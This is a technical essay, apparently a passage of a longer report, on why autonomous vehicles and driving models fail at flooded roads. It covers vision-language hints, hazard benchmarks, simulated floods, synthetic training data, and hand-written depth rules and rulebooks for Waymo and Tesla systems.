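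A network trained only on driving data can learn about floods only from that data, while a vision-language model can also learn from text, including the many accounts of people who drowned in their cars. Waymo's design is meant to use such knowledge. It has a fast sensor encoder and a slower vision-language model, and a decoder plans the car's path from the output of both. Waymo trained the vision-language model using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned it on its own driving data.

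Waymo's published example is a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a system that checks only for free space would drive past. The vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn round. A flooded lane is similar because no object blocks it, and a system has to recognize the water to identify the danger. Waymo gave no figures with its example on how often such a signal changes a car's route.

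For a flood, the knowledge would have to survive several steps.

Gemini's training text surely includes warnings about flooded roads, but what it learned from them helps a driving model only if it remains after fine-tuning. Waymo's driving data probably contain far more wet streets that the car crossed safely than dangerous ones. Fine-tuning on these data could weaken the link between water and danger, or usefully teach the model that most water is harmless.

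The model then has to recognise the flood in front of the car. Waymo describes the model as working from camera data, so it may lack the lidar data in which gaps can reveal water. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* adds that vision-language models lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. This hardly matters for a burning car, since even a small fire is dangerous, but the danger of water depends on its depth. A model that has learned the rule "never drive through floodwater" but can't tell 5 cm of water from 50 cm will warn about too many streets or too few.

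Waymo calls these models too slow for real-time control but hasn't published how long they take. At 40 mph a car travels 18 m per second, so if the warning takes one second, the water has to be in view from 67 m away instead of 49 m. At 67 m, the water is a thin strip in the image. On a slow street the car travels a much shorter distance during the delay, which would fit a defect limited to faster roads.

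Even if the warning arrives in time, the decoder may give it little weight. During training, the decoder learns how much weight to give the model's contributions, which Waymo calls "hints", from how often they improve the path. In ordinary driving they rarely do, because the fast encoder nearly always provides enough information already. A rare but very important hint can therefore end up with as little weight as a rare, unimportant one.

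Finally, the knowledge has to carry over from the large teacher models to the smaller student models that run on the car. Suppose one scene in 100,000 shows deep water and all scenes count equally. A student that gets every flood wrong but matches its teacher everywhere else still matches it on 99.999% of scenes. Waymo could guard against this by testing the student on floods separately, and may well do so.

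Waymo published this design several months before the San Antonio flood, but it hasn't said whether a vision-language model was running on that car. If one was, its warning may have been lost at any of these steps, or it may have made the car slow down.

### Experiments with hazards added to real scenes

Researchers outside the companies test open models, whose weights anyone can download. None of the experiments below tests floods. The closest is a category in *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving situations that lists standing water and flooding among its road-surface hazards, along with potholes, ice and oil. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorts the recordings, and a clip counts as valuable only if the unusual thing clearly changed how the car drove. This is a sensible way to find examples of reactions, but it would give a low score to a clip in which the car drove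 into floodwater without reacting, which is the most important failure to find for floods.

Several research groups have run tests similar to the single-cue test with other hazards. They edited a hazard into a real scene, ran the model on the original and edited versions, and compared the planned paths. Most of the models were vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models extended to also output a path.

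*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,181 such pairs. About 17% of them have a road-surface hazard, such as a collapsed stretch of road, which, like a flood, is flat and undrivable. Each of the seven driving models planned a path into the hazard region in more than 78% of the edited scenes. The team also scored each path from 0 for entering the region to 100 for keeping the full safety distance. On the road-surface scenes, the four models with published results averaged between 8 and 21, about the same as on the other hazards. The models often changed their paths after the edit, but the model that changed its paths most wasn't the safest.

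The same team asked a general vision-language model to choose one of five strategies, such as slowing down or stopping. Its choice was acceptable in 52% of the scenes and too lax in 46%. When a second model first checked for a list of known hazard types and reported what it found, 71% of the choices were acceptable and 29% were too lax. The model seems to use its general knowledge better when prompted to, which supports the idea of hints. But picking a strategy from a list is much easier than planning a path.

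Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) controlled the edits more tightly in *ReactBench-AD*. They placed a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car exactly where the recorded car was about to drive, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. An ordinary object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they were easy to see. The team then counted how many more of a model's plans were safe when the object was visible to it than when it wasn't. The table gives that gain in percentage points for objects two seconds ahead, in 3,228 scenes.

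| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Lack of time doesn't explain these results, because the cars were moving at 40 km/h at most. Braking steadily at 2.8 m/s² from that speed stops a car within the distance it would otherwise cover in two seconds. NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models did better in scenes recorded with the cameras they were trained on, but even in the best case there, 62% of the plans were unsafe.

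*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares driving models with human drivers. On a scale of hazard sensitivity from −1 to 1, people scored 0.57 and six models scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The paper also reports a rank correlation for scaling, which is similar to the depth test. Five of the six models scored below zero on it, two of them clearly. People scored only 0.13, so a flood test should compare a model with the physics of the car as well as with human drivers.

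These results don't show how often the models would fail at floods. A pedestrian two seconds ahead requires immediate braking, while a driver can often see a flood from further away. On the other hand, water is flat and hard to recognise, and most of these models have had far more chances to learn about pedestrians than floods. The tests also score a single plan made at one moment, so a model that would brake half a second later gets no credit.

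### Stated reasons and planned paths

The Alpamayo models write a sentence of reasoning before they plan a path, so the reasons test can be applied to them. Theodoridis and colleagues found that in most scenes with an added pedestrian, the sentence changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing down or stopping, but the planned path usually didn't slow the car enough. When the researchers gave the models an instruction to stop immediately, both still collided in most cases.

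They also swapped the sentences between the two versions of a scene. A sentence about a pedestrian had little effect when the images showed no pedestrian. When the pedestrian was visible, the matching sentence made the path safer than the sentence from the empty scene did. So the text had some influence, though less than the images. When a stationary car was added, the reasoning was often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and mostly planned to keep its distance as if the car were moving.

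In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the models' own reasoning and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase to allow for models that react to any change of wording. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved its path by an average of 0.64 m, about a fifth of the effect of blanking out the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to meaningless filler or missing text than to a changed decision.

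In 71 of 155 scenes, without any editing, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side named in its reasoning, slightly less often than expected by chance. A bend in the road could hide a small sideways move in any one scene, but across all the scenes, the typical end point after "left" was only 1 cm from the typical end point after "right".

AutoVLA's paths matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing its stated decision had little effect on them. The images or the navigation instruction probably determined both the text and the path. A model's explanation can therefore be accurate nearly every time without influencing the driving. So a car that stops at a flooded road and reports deep water may have stopped because of a barricade, and may drive on when there isn't one.

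Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the images. The new reasoning correctly left out the erased object every time, but the new path didn't always follow the new reasoning.

Elluswamy said in his talk that Tesla's network can reason in words when needed and then act consistently with that reasoning. Nobody outside Tesla has tested this, and the open models may be worse than Tesla's. Training can make a model's reasons and actions agree more closely, and *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several attempts, including rewards for consistency. Accurate path prediction alone doesn't produce this agreement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models that predicted paths best were among the most likely to give reasons that Gemini judged inconsistent with the path.

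### Information that the driving part doesn't use

Researchers can also probe a network to find out what it represents. They record the network's internal numbers while it processes many scenes, then train a simple model to predict something from those numbers, such as the depth of the water. If its predictions are accurate on new scenes, the network contains that information. Elluswamy described a related method at Tesla, where engineers can prompt the driving network to output road boundaries, objects or the occupied space around the car. No one appears to have published a probe of a driving network for water depth.

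An experiment by Theodoridis and colleagues comes close to a probe for blocked roads. The team froze ReCogDrive's vision-language model and trained only the action head, which turns that model's output into a path. They trained it on 11,742 scenes edited to put an object in the road, each with a path that braked for the object. They mixed in equal numbers of ordinary scenes and scenes with the object off to the side, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for any sign of editing. After just 276 training steps, the average gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the score for ordinary driving fell from 86.2 to 86.0.

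The retrained model also braked more often for standing animals, a gain of 28.1 points, although the added training data included none. In unedited images of real cars blocking the road, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The vision-language model hadn't changed, so it probably already contained the information that something blocked the road, and the action head had never learned to use it.

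Ordinary driving training may have made this worse. ReCogDrive went through three stages: general training on driving scenes, imitation of human drivers, and reinforcement learning. Its benchmark score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. Over the same stages, at speeds below 20 km/h, the gain in safe plans for a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The action head also changed after the first stage, which may explain part of the drop from 10.4 to 4.9.

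A vision-language model could therefore recognise deep floodwater while the part that plans the path does not use that information. A little extra training might be enough to connect the two, as it was for animals. But the animals, like the training objects, stood upright in the lane, and a detector can treat anything upright in the lane as a reason to brake, so the result may not carry over to water, which lies flat. The extra training would also help only if the frozen part represents how deep the water is, because braking for every surface that looks like water would bring back the needless stops seen in San Francisco.

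## Simulated floods and targeted data collection

Theodoridis and colleagues used 11,742 edited scenes to teach a driving model to brake for objects in its lane. Doing the same for floods would probably take thousands of scenes of both deep and shallow water. A developer without these scenes can simulate floods or search for real ones.

### The Waymo World Model

Some driving simulators rebuild a street from recordings, so they can show little that the sensors didn't record. A world model instead generates the scene by predicting the next moment from the previous ones and the car's actions, then continuing from its own prediction.

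In February 2026, about ten weeks before the San Antonio flood, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which can generate events its fleet has never encountered. It is built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Those videos almost certainly include floods, so the model could learn what a flooded street looks like even if no Waymo had ever driven near one. Because ordinary video contains no lidar data, Waymo trained the model further to produce the lidar points its sensors would record, as well as camera images.

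Engineers can control the simulation by changing the car's driving actions, for example to rerun a recorded drive with a different decision, or by changing the layout of the roads, traffic signals and other road users. They can also type a description to change the weather or time of day, or to create a new scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo would have recorded in the same place. This may be the best option for floods, since the videos show real water and many drivers have filmed flooded roads.

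One of Waymo's published examples is a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant floodwater, with furniture floating in it. So Waymo could simulate a flooded street before April, but it didn't say that its driving software had trained or been tested on one, only that simulating such events prepares the software for rare situations. Even if the software trained on that scene, a cul-de-sac with still water is very different from a 40 mph road beside a creek. The San Antonio incident is therefore not evidence that training on simulated floods fails.

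### Appearance, depth and consequences

A simulated flood has to produce realistic data for every sensor. The lidar data are probably the hardest part, because the model learned to generate them from Waymo's own recordings, which probably include few floods. If the model fills the water's surface with points, as it would for asphalt, a policy trained on the result will not learn that a gap in the lidar data can mean water. Generators can learn such effects. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu et al., 2025) describes an NVIDIA system whose generated lidar scans lose more points when the text prompt specifies rain, as real scans do in rain. But wet roads are far more common in driving data than floods.

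The developer also needs to know how deep the simulated water is. A video generator can draw water halfway up a car door without recording its depth. A graphics engine draws the scene from a water level the developer sets, so the depth is known. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) used a graphics engine to make more than 1.7 million images of single vehicles in water from 0 to 40 cm deep, in steps of 5 cm, with seven types of vehicle and four kinds of lighting. The deepest level is the published still-water limit for a large passenger car, so a robotaxi developer would have to add deeper water. Kang, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *MultiFloodSynth*, a similar dataset with five flood levels, and report that it improved flood detection.

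Engine-rendered images tend to look less realistic than generated video, but a developer could combine the two. Ren and colleagues' system turns a plain geometric layout of lanes and boxes into realistic video, and in principle the layout could include a water surface at a known height.

Finally, the simulation has to reproduce what water does to a real car. Waymo says its world model follows driving inputs, but a real car stops following them once it floats. Waymo has also called its simulation physically correct and said that it keeps a compact description of objects and roads alongside the images. It hasn't said whether this description includes water depth or whether a simulated car can float.

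### Why harmless floods teach the wrong lesson

Suppose a policy is learning by reinforcement in simulation. It gets 10 points for reaching the other side of a flooded stretch, loses 5 for stopping and turning back, and loses 1,000 if the water disables the car. If $h$ is the probability that the water disables the simulated car, driving in earns on average

$$10(1-h) - 1000h = 10 - 1010h$$

Stopping is better when this is below −5, which happens when $h$ is above about 1.5%. The table compares three ways to build the simulator.

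| Simulator | Driving into 10 cm | Driving into 60 cm | Stopping | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water changes only the images | 10 | 10 | −5 | Drive into both |
| Run ends in deep water, with no penalty | 10 | 0 | −5 | Drive into both |
| Deep water disables the car | 10 | −1,000 | −5 | Drive through 10 cm, stop at 60 cm |

If water changes only the images, $h$ is zero at every depth and the policy loses 15 points each time it stops. Adding more floods makes this worse. A policy that had learned from careful drivers to stop at deep water would gradually unlearn it.

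The last simulator works only if the policy can distinguish the two depths. If the depths look the same and are equally common, $h$ is 0.5, driving in gives an average reward of −495, and the policy learns to stop for all water. A developer therefore needs realistic depth cues as well as a realistic penalty.

The simulator could also penalize the car for entering water above a fixed depth, without fully modeling how cars float. This would have much the same effect, as long as the simulator stores the depth. Penalizing only collisions would not, because a car that floats into a creek may not hit anything. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy suggested using Tesla's learned simulator for reinforcement learning this way, by letting the car drive and checking that it doesn't collide with anything for a very long time.

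World models also tend to leave out bad outcomes because their training data contain few of them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two published models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam videos of 100 real crashes. Each model received the image from half a second before the crash and the path the car actually took, then generated what came next. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the simulated car left its given path or stopped getting closer to the other vehicle.

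The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers then trained their own model on a roughly equal mix of routine driving and accident videos, giving extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. This model generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also generated crashes in 8% of 50 harmless clips from the same source, compared with 2% for the other two models.

Simulated floods probably need the same correction. A world model trained mostly on examples of cars getting through water will show the simulated car getting through too, so its training data should include cars that stalled or floated. The scoring would also have to change, because the crash test counted leaving the given path as an error, and a simulated car in deep water should leave it.

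### Finding and using real floods

A fleet records far more driving than a company can store, so the cars can save only some of it. Elluswamy listed several ways to trigger saving a clip: fixed conditions, small neural networks that detect one kind of scene, and comparisons between what the driving model predicted and what happened. For floods, a fixed condition might be fast wipers followed by a U-turn, and a small network could detect water across the lane. A comparison would save clips where the model would have driven on but the person turned back. It would miss cases where both would drive in, which may be common if the model was trained on drivers who cross flooded roads.

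Triggers for rare events also save many irrelevant clips. Suppose 1 clip in 100,000 shows a flooded lane, and a network flags all of these but also flags 1 in every 1,000 other clips. In a million clips, it flags 10 floods and about 1,000 false positives. A person or a larger model then has to check about 100 clips for each flood.

Waymo says it starts instead from poor decisions its driverless cars have already made. Its Critic, a set of models that evaluate driving, searches the cars' records for these decisions. Waymo then generates a better alternative for each one and trains the driving software on it. For the San Antonio recording, the alternative might be a path that ends ten metres before the water. By August 2026, Waymo was also using feedback from riders and local communities to find problems, and automatic labelling to sort the data.

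A critic should easily find a car that got stuck. A car that got through 45 cm of water by luck is much harder to find, because nothing in the recording went wrong. To flag it, the critic needs an estimate of the water's depth and a reason to treat that depth as dangerous.

Developers can also stage floods, which is easier than staging crashes because the water stays in place, the car only has to approach it, and the right action is known in advance. Engineers could flood part of a test track to a measured depth and raise the level by 5 cm between runs. Waymo validates its cars on closed courses but hasn't said whether it floods the courses. After a real flood, a team can record the flooded road and return to record it again when it's dry, as Malone and colleagues did near Brisbane.

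The next step is to retrain the model on a mix of real and synthetic data. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that adding all available synthetic data often makes a driving model worse, because the data are repetitive, noisy and unlike real driving. Their system, AutoScale, sorts scenes into groups, measures how well the model drives in each group, and adds synthetic scenes to the groups where the model drives badly. AutoScale outperformed ordinary mixing while using fewer synthetic scenes.

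AutoScale would need a change before it could help with floods, because it groups scenes by the road map, the other road users and the car's motion. A street could end up in the same group whether it was flooded or dry. If the model drove well on the dry street, its failures in the flood would barely lower the group's score.

After retraining, the developer has to check that the new version handles the old failures. Tesla keeps a database of them and runs the latest network on each one. The new network may take a different path from the original car, so the learned simulator generates what the cameras would have recorded along the new path. Elluswamy showed a clip of a Tesla passing rather close to a pedestrian, then showed a newer network moving aside much earlier in the same situation. Tesla also changes recorded scenes, for instance by making another car cut in.

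Tesla and Waymo differ most in whose driving they collect. Elluswamy's examples of rare clips come from people driving their own cars, who encounter many floods and make both good and bad decisions about them. Waymo now has far more driverless mileage than manual mileage, and argues that nothing can replace driverless mileage. A driverless car records what the software does at the water, while a human driver may take over before the software's mistake has consequences. But if Waymo waits for its own cars to make mistakes in deep water, it may lose a car each time it learns from one.

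Elluswamy pointed out that a simulator can also learn from bad human driving, since it has to reproduce the consequences of any action. A recording of someone driving into a flood and floating away is very useful for training the simulator, even though the policy shouldn't learn to imitate it.

Neither company has published whether retraining made its cars stop for deep water.

### Measured gains from synthetic data

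Published measurements of driving and object detection mostly cover bad weather and rare events other than floods, but they give some idea of how much generated data can help.

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide nearly the whole vehicle from behind. They had found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted a world model with a few real clips, generated 500 more, and added these to 50,000 real clips of general driving. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took real front-camera videos of rare events, generated the missing side views, and fine-tuned NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 driving model on them. Ren and colleagues took real clips and added generated versions that changed the weather and lighting.

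| Work | Measurement | Without generated data | With generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Tree-carrying trucks detected | 1.0% | 69.7% |
| Ren and colleagues | Lane detection score in rain, 2,000 real clips | 0.458 | 0.506 |
| Ren and colleagues | Path prediction error, 30,000 real clips | 1.307 | 1.183 |
| Ren and colleagues | Path prediction error, 135,000 real clips | 1.026 | 0.976 |
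| Liu and colleagues | Driving score in simulated rare events | 0.716 | 0.748 |

The truck result is by far the largest. Detection of ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%. The test had only 99 labelled examples, probably of a few trucks, so the exact figure is uncertain. The task also suited a generator, because the detector only had to learn an unusual appearance. A detector could learn in the same way to recognise a brown sheet across the road as water, but this would not teach it whether the water is 10 or 60 cm deep.

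Ren and colleagues achieved about half of the improvement in rain without a world model, by using simple image filters to imitate rain, fog and darkness. The filters raised the score from 0.458 to 0.483. Generated clips also helped less when there was more real data, cutting the path error by 9% with 30,000 real clips and by 5% with 135,000. This decline matters less for floods, since even a very large dataset may contain few of them.

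In the same study, generated clips of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns reduced the path error around pedestrians and other vulnerable road users from 0.774 to 0.692, even though they made up at most 2% of the training set. The overall error hardly changed, from 0.920 to 0.923. Larger additions didn't always help. In one test that used all six cameras, a main measure of object detection fell slightly, from 0.221 to 0.219, when half the clips in each round of training were synthetic.

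In Liu and colleagues' test, Alpamayo R1 scored 0.534 before fine-tuning and 0.748 after fine-tuning with generated side views. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen real clips had already raised the score to 0.716, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 85% of the improvement. With real side views, the score was 0.764. Generated views were nearly as good as real ones here, but the rare events were real, and the test took place in a simulator.

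### Checking simulators against reality

The main objection to synthetic data is that a policy learns the generator's mistakes, and a test in the same simulator can't reveal them. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that systems built to generate dangerous scenes may produce implausible ones, and that better results on those scenes may not reduce the risk on real roads. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) fine-tuned driving models on difficult scenes generated to exploit each model's weaknesses. Each model improved most on the scenes made for it, which is a reason for caution about synthetic data.

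Automatic filters catch only some errors. Ren and colleagues used a vision-language model to check generated clips for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and similar faults, and discarded 3% of them. A clip of a car driving smoothly through 60 cm of water has none of these faults and would probably pass.

Comparing simulated floods with real recordings is a stronger check. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, compares simulation with reality separately for scenes, sensing and control. To compare sensing, a developer could generate copies of the floods recorded near Brisbane and run the same water detector on the real and generated versions. If the detector finds the real water from 20 m away but the generated water from 60 m, the simulated flood is too easy to detect. The real recordings used for this check must not be in the generator's training data.

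The simulated car's motion needs a separate check against a real car. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a real vehicle repeating a spin that a controller had learned in simulation. The vehicle turned by about the right amount and slid at nearly the predicted angle, 87.6° compared with 85°. But the simulator's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, and its peak roll was about a tenth of the real roll. A flood simulation could likewise predict the right outcome from the wrong forces, and then fail at another depth or flow speed. The tank tests by Smith and colleagues offer one such check, because a simulated Toyota Yaris should lose grip and float at the same depths as the real one.

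A developer can also compare how the whole driving system behaves on real and simulated roads. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested the same system three times each on a real road, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with images reconstructed from real footage. The reconstructed images produced paths closer to the real ones than the ordinary simulator did. The same comparison at a staged flood, with a safety driver on board, would show whether the car begins to brake at the same distance from real and simulated water.

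The Wisconsin researchers ran a related test with a van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart. In six trials, a safety driver approached the dummy and braked when it crossed. At ten moments in each trial, a world model simulated both driving on and braking, and a scoring function selected one. Before the dummy began to cross, the selection was right every time with Vista and in 90% of cases with the model trained on accidents. Once the dummy was crossing, the scoring function selected braking in only 30% of cases with Vista, but every time with the other model.

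All three errors of the model trained on accidents were decisions to brake slightly too early. It had never trained on recordings from the van, so what it had learned carried over to a new camera and place. Generating a 25-frame clip takes 23 seconds, which is far too slow for use on the road but matters less for training and testing. A flood version of this experiment would replace the dummy with water of varying depth.

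## Rules written by hand for flooded roads

A developer can write a car's response to deep water into the software instead of training the car on examples. A rule such as "stop before water deeper than 15 cm" needs no recordings or simulations of floods, because published limits and tank tests already show roughly what depth is dangerous. Engineers can read the rule, try it at 14 cm and 16 cm, and change the number if it is wrong. With a trained network, they can find out how the car responds to 16 cm of water only by testing it, and the response may differ from one street to the next. A rule also works from the day the cars receive it.

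But the rule depends on the rest of the system for the depth it compares with 15 cm, and for carrying out the stop.

### Where a rule can act

A planner typically compares several possible paths, and a rule can enter that comparison as a cost. The planner picks the path $\tau$ with the lowest total

$$J(\tau) = \sum_k w_k\, c_k(\tau)$$

where each $c_k$ measures one drawback of the path, such as lost time, hard braking or deep water, and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose water costs one point for every centimetre above 10 cm, and stopping on a quiet street costs 20 points. The car then stops for water deeper than 30 cm. If stopping on a fast road costs 60 points because of the traffic behind, the car stops only for water deeper than 70 cm. It drives into 60 cm of water, and the rule has worked exactly as written. This would produce a defect limited to faster roads, like the one in Waymo's recall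 report, but nothing public shows that Waymo's planner works this way.

A stricter option is to treat water above the limit as a forbidden area, like a wall, which no path may cross however much traffic is waiting. But if the car is already in the water, because it misjudged the edge or the flood rose around it, every path starts inside the forbidden area. A car with no permitted path normally stops, which is the wrong response, since Volvo advises drivers in floodwater to drive on carefully or reverse out. The rule therefore needs an exception that lets the car leave, preferably the way it came.

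The last option is a veto, in which a separate checker rejects the planner's chosen path if it enters deep water. This protects against mistakes in the planner, including a badly chosen weight. It doesn't protect against mistakes in perception if the checker uses the same depth estimate as the planner, because then both miss the same flood.

The checker also has to veto a dangerous path early. A car at 40 mph needs about 49 m to stop with firm braking. If the veto comes 20 m before the water, the same braking still leaves the car going about 34 mph when it reaches the edge. The car also needs a safe replacement path, such as a gentle stop in the lane or a turn into a side street.

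Rules can also act before the trip starts, by keeping cars away from certain roads in certain weather.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's validation layer, which the company calls "non-negotiable", is a checker of this kind. According to Waymo, it tests each path against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

The checker is itself based on AI. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques, but doesn't explain how they fit together. The limits may be fixed while a trained network judges whether a path respects them. In that case, an engineer could read the limits but not how the network reaches its judgement, and a written rule would lose some of its advantage.

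Waymo hasn't published a list of the limits, and no public source mentions water depth or flooding among them. The phrase could cover whether a car floats, since that is a physical matter, but it could equally refer to how hard the tyres can brake or how tightly the car can turn. Traffic law helps when somebody has closed the road, but there may be no barricade or sign in the first minutes of a flash flood. Waymo also hasn't said how the layer rated the path into the water in San Antonio, or whether that car had the layer in its present form.

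Waymo generally prefers fewer rules. In the same post, it argues for large models that learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". That is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's description of Waymo's system as rules-based. The Next Web treats the floods as proof that nobody can write a rule for every scenario. That general point is fair, and Elluswamy makes a similar one about coding trade-offs by hand. But deep water on a road is a foreseeable hazard with published limits, and the recall report doesn't show whether Waymo had a rule that failed or had no rule.

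### A 15 cm rule

One possible rule is "stop if the chance that the water is deeper than 15 cm is above 1%". The depth is a cautious choice for a robotaxi. Under the Australian limits, a large passenger car can withstand 15 cm of water moving at 3 m/s, the fastest flow the limits allow. A car that obeys the rule therefore doesn't have to measure the current, as long as the water moves no faster than that. The 1% threshold implies that entering deeper water is 100 times as bad as stopping.

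Suppose the car estimates the depth as $m$, and the true depth follows a normal distribution around $m$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The chance that the water is deeper than 15 cm is then

$$P(D > 15) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{15 - m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is above 1% whenever

$$m > 15 - 2.33\,\sigma$$

If the car's depth estimate has an error of 2 cm, the car stops once the estimate passes about 10 cm. With an error of 8 cm, the threshold falls to −3.6 cm, so the car stops for any water it can see. Even when it estimates a depth of zero, the formula gives a 3% chance that the water is deeper than 15 cm. The error must be below about 6.4 cm for the car to cross even the thinnest film of water.

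The table shows how often the car would stop at water of a known depth.

| True depth | Error of 2 cm | Error of 4 cm | Error of 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | under 0.1% | 18% | 100% |
| 5 cm | 0.4% | 43% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 43% | 86% | 100% |
| 15 cm | 99% | 99% | 100% |

All three cars are safe at 15 cm, but the one with the 8 cm error is unusable in the rain. All three use the same rule, so the difference comes entirely from the sensing. For a camera like the one used near Brisbane, on a road that slopes down at 4%, 2 cm of depth corresponds to about one row of pixels at 49 m. The usable version of the rule therefore needs nearly the best measurement such a camera could make from that distance.

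A developer could reduce the needless stops by programming the car to expect shallow water, since most water on roads is shallow. The 8 cm car would then cross many puddles, because a strong expectation reduces the weight given to an uncertain reading. During a flash flood, that expectation would be wrong and would make the car more likely to cross water that is too deep.

The normal distribution also underestimates the chance of large errors. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, an error of 50 cm would practically never happen. But a current that has carried away half a metre of road produces an error of that size, and a parked car's reflection could too, by making its partly submerged wheels look whole. The formula would give a negligible risk in both cases. An engineer can add a separate allowance for washed-out roads, such as never crossing moving water that hides the surface, but this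 is another rule with its own threshold.

A rule about speed needs less precise sensing. The car could slow down as it approaches any water, so that it can always stop before the edge, and decide later whether to drive through. With the same delay and braking as before, a car 10 m from the water can stop in time if it is going no faster than about 16 mph (26 km/h). At that distance, it views the water from a steeper angle and can locate the edge more accurately. The car should stop if the depth is still uncertain at the water's edge, because slowing down alone would not keep it from driving in.

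### The stalled car in Austin

Around the start of May 2026, a Waymo stopped on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin, just south of 5th Street, and blocked a lane. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* says water over the roadway apparently caused the stop and other vehicles had to move around the car. According to Traffic Technology Today, witnesses reported that human drivers in the adjacent lane got through without difficulty. If the water in the Waymo's lane was as shallow as it looked, the car held up traffic unnecessarily.

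The drivers in the next lane are only weak evidence that it was. Roads are usually higher in the middle than at the kerb, so two lanes can hold different depths, and drivers who get through a flood haven't necessarily judged it well. Nobody has published the depth of the water or the car's log, and Waymo didn't answer FOX 7 Austin's request for comment. It isn't known whether a written rule stopped the car. One guess is that Waymo had made its cars more cautious after the San Antonio flood, which happened less than two weeks before the stall.

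Wilkins, in *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle*, describes a second video from the same storm, in which at least two Waymos drive into a flooded stretch in the south-east of the city and stop in the water. Together, the videos suggest that the cars were not following a simple rule to stop at every visible pool. A large error in estimating depth could explain both videos, because it could make a car stop too early in one place and too late in another. Many other explanations are possible, including a detector that missed the water in the south-east until the cars were in it.

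One needless stop does little harm. If a stopped car delays 100 others by 30 seconds each, the total delay is 50 minutes. But a rule makes every car in the fleet stop under the same conditions, and a storm creates those conditions all over the city at once. Suppose the cars meet 10,000 puddles of 5 cm in one morning. The 15 cm rule causes about 40 needless stops if the depth error is 2 cm, and about 4,300 if it is 4 cm.

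Each stopped car may also need help from a person. Barmann reports that several Waymos stalled on Oak Street in San Francisco on 18 November. A passenger whose car kept pulling over at the time wrote that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff, and he guessed that too many people were calling. Firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city that morning, and stopped robotaxis are a more serious problem when fire engines need the road.

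### Ranking rules that conflict

A car with a flood rule must also follow rules against stopping on a fast road, blocking traffic, crossing a solid line and getting in the way of a fire engine. When it reaches the water, it may have to break one of these rules. A weighted sum settles such conflicts, but the outcome depends on weights whose combined effect is hard to predict, as in the example of the 60-point stop.

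Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, proposed an alternative called rulebooks in 2019. Each rule gives every possible path a score for how badly the path breaks it, with zero for a path that keeps it. The developer ranks the rules by importance. Path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ does, $y$ breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly than $x$ does.

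Here is how that works for a car in front of 60 cm of water when the limit is 15 cm. The columns list the rules from most to least important.

| Path | Collision | Water above the limit | Time blocking the lane | Crossing a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 45 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Stop in the lane | 0 | 0 | 10 min | 0 |
| Turn round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Turning round is the best path. It breaks the rule about the solid line, but driving on would break the more important rule about water, and stopping in the lane would break the rule about blocking traffic, which is also more important. If oncoming traffic made a turn risky, the collision rule would exclude it and the car would stop. The car drives into the water only if turning round and stopping would each break a rule that ranks above the rule about water.

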